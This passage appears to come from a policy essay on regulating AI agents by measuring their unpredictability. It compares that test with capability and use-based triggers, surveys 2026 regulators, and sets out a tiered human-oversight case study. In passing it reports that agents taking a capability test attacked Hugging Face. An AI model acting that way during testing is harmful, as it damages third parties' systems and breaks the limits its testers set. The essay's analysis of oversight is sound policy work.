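Dividing the task is harder to prevent. Suppose one agent finds sellers, another compares their offers and a third pays. The paying agent scores zero, because it pays whatever invoice it receives. The other two might have 0.7 bits of uncertainty each, given what they receive, so all three pass. But the uncertainties add up:

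uncertainty about the chain = uncertainty at the first stage + uncertainty at each later stage, given the earlier ones

The whole chain has 1.4 bits and should fail. Companies can similarly avoid compute thresholds by spreading one training run across reporting boundaries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

The rule could treat everything that acts on one customer request, from search to payment, as a single system. IMDA advises organisations to test agents separately and together, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents interact. If the agent that makes the payment belongs to another company, the tester may have no access to it. The law could then make the company that accepts the request responsible for the whole system.

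Finally, a developer could have the agent ask the customer for approval before every purchase. This would greatly reduce the danger if the customer reads the requests, but not if they approve everything. A tester could add some obviously bad purchases to the queue and count how many the customer rejects.

### Harmless systems caught and harmful ones missed

Even an honestly reported score would lead to errors. If an office asks its agent to surprise the team with something for under 20 euros, a good agent should be hard to predict, so it would exceed the limit. A program that writes random poems would also exceed it.

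A harmful system can score low because it does the same harm every time. Reed and colleagues describe an automated system used by the Dutch tax authority that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority then recovered their supposed debts in ways that caused serious long-term damage. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence. The harm lay in the pattern of the system's decisions, and a system that followed the same pattern more consistently would have scored lower.

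Moving the limit so that the test flags fewer harmless agents also makes it miss more dangerous ones, and vice versa. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and the test flags 15 of them and 10% of the harmless ones. It then flags 113 agents, 98 of them harmless, and misses five dangerous ones. Such a test might be good enough for choosing which agents to inspect more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

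The main alternatives lead to different errors. Capability tests measure the most dangerous things an agent can do, such as breaking into a bank's computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers capabilities a more direct trigger for regulation than compute, but notes that people often discover them only after training or even release. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one.

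An agent can be very unpredictable without being very capable. Toner and colleagues describe an agent that participants at a 2024 workshop asked to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tests, it had once reserved the right book at the wrong branch and once got both right. The agent was incompetent and erratic, but its mistakes were unlikely to cause anything worse than a trip to the wrong library.

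Use-based categories classify systems by their purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's list of high-risk areas covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The rules for these systems will apply from December 2027. Lawyers can often classify a system this way by reading a product description, which costs much less than running thousands of tests. But such a list does not distinguish between systems in the same category, and Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act's rigid requirements for covering both too much and too little. A process that suits credit scoring may not suit content moderation, and systems that produce deepfakes do not fit neatly into the high-risk categories.

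The table applies the three kinds of trigger to four systems:

| System | More than 1 bit of uncertainty? | Dangerous capabilities? | On the EU's high-risk list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, catalogue only | No | Depends on the model | No |
| Purchasing agent, open web | Yes | Depends on the model | No |
| Recruitment program that rejects everyone over 50 | No, for an observer who sees the ages | No | Yes |
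| Program that writes random poems | Yes | No | No |

Only unpredictability separates the two purchasing agents, and only the list of uses identifies the recruitment program.

### Regulators and standards bodies in 2026

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) surveyed standards for robots, medical devices, cars and other machines, and found that most existing standards contained little, if anything, about autonomy or uncertainty.

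By 2026 autonomy appeared in several official texts, but only as a factor to consider. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The Commission's AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, and that work could eventually produce a measure.

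A draft European standard on risk management requires companies to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, according to Nannini and colleagues. The draft was still confidential when they wrote in April, so outsiders could not tell whether it contained a scale for measuring either one. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three pillars as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, none of which is about measuring autonomy or unpredictability.

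Reed and colleagues report that British regulators' guidance on autonomous AI was still at the research or consultation stage in July. But a review for the UK's financial regulator recommended that the regulator develop its own AI agents to supervise companies. These agents could collect the kind of live data that a measure of unpredictability needs. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold covered the compute a model uses while it runs.

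Singapore came closest to using unpredictability. IMDA's framework treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each. More autonomy, harder tasks and more complex systems make an agent less predictable, which raises the likelihood of error. Sensitive data, low tolerance for error, permission to change records and irreversible actions raise the impact. The framework does not quantify any of these factors.

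### Counting unpredictability only where harm is serious

One of IMDA's case studies shows a combined rule at work. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- The agent handles password resets and similar requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. These make up 60% of requests.
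- For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos sorted the requests by their possible consequences and by whether people could supervise the work, instead of scoring unpredictability. Sorting this way is much easier than estimating entropies, but it can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. An engineer can undo a password reset in a minute, but if the agent reset the password for an impostor, the engineer can't undo the exposure of any files the impostor has already read.

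A legislature could account for unpredictability by multiplying the score in bits by the severity of the harm. But a system that was certain to cause a disaster would then score zero, and an old minefield would score close to zero. The legislature could instead impose strict duties only if both the unpredictability and the possible harm exceed a limit. This would exempt the poetry program, but it would also leave predictable systems to ordinary law, even those nearly certain to do serious harm.

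It would be better to replace the bits with the highest probability of serious loss that is consistent with the tests:

upper limit on average loss = upper limit on the chance of serious loss × most the agent could lose

The 300 catalogue purchases included no serious loss, so the 95% upper limit on the chance of one is about 1%. On the web, 15 of 300 purchases ended in a serious loss or something unforeseen, which gives an upper limit of about 8%. The results per purchase depend on how much money the agent can spend:

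| Setting | Spending limit of 200 euros | Access to an account with 50,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Closed catalogue | 2 euros | 500 euros |
| Open web | 16 euros | 4,000 euros |

The agent that uses the catalogue without a spending limit now looks far more dangerous than the one that uses the web with a limit, although the catalogue agent's entropy is much lower. A developer could improve the result by making the agent safer, restricting what it can do or testing it more. An agent with only 30 clean test runs would have an upper limit of about 10%, so a lack of evidence would count against it.

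Some harms have no obvious price. A spending limit does not stop the agent from leaking an office's customer records, so the law would need a separate list of irreversible harms, each with its own maximum probability.

The rule would also have to account for reach. If 10,000 offices each make one catalogue purchase a day with a limit of 200 euros, the upper limit on their combined average loss is 20,000 euros a day, which an insurer could plan for. But if a faulty update made every copy of the agent fail on the same morning, the offices could lose 2 million euros. IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually. If the developer sent each update to 100 offices first, the loss on that first morning could not exceed 20,000 euros.
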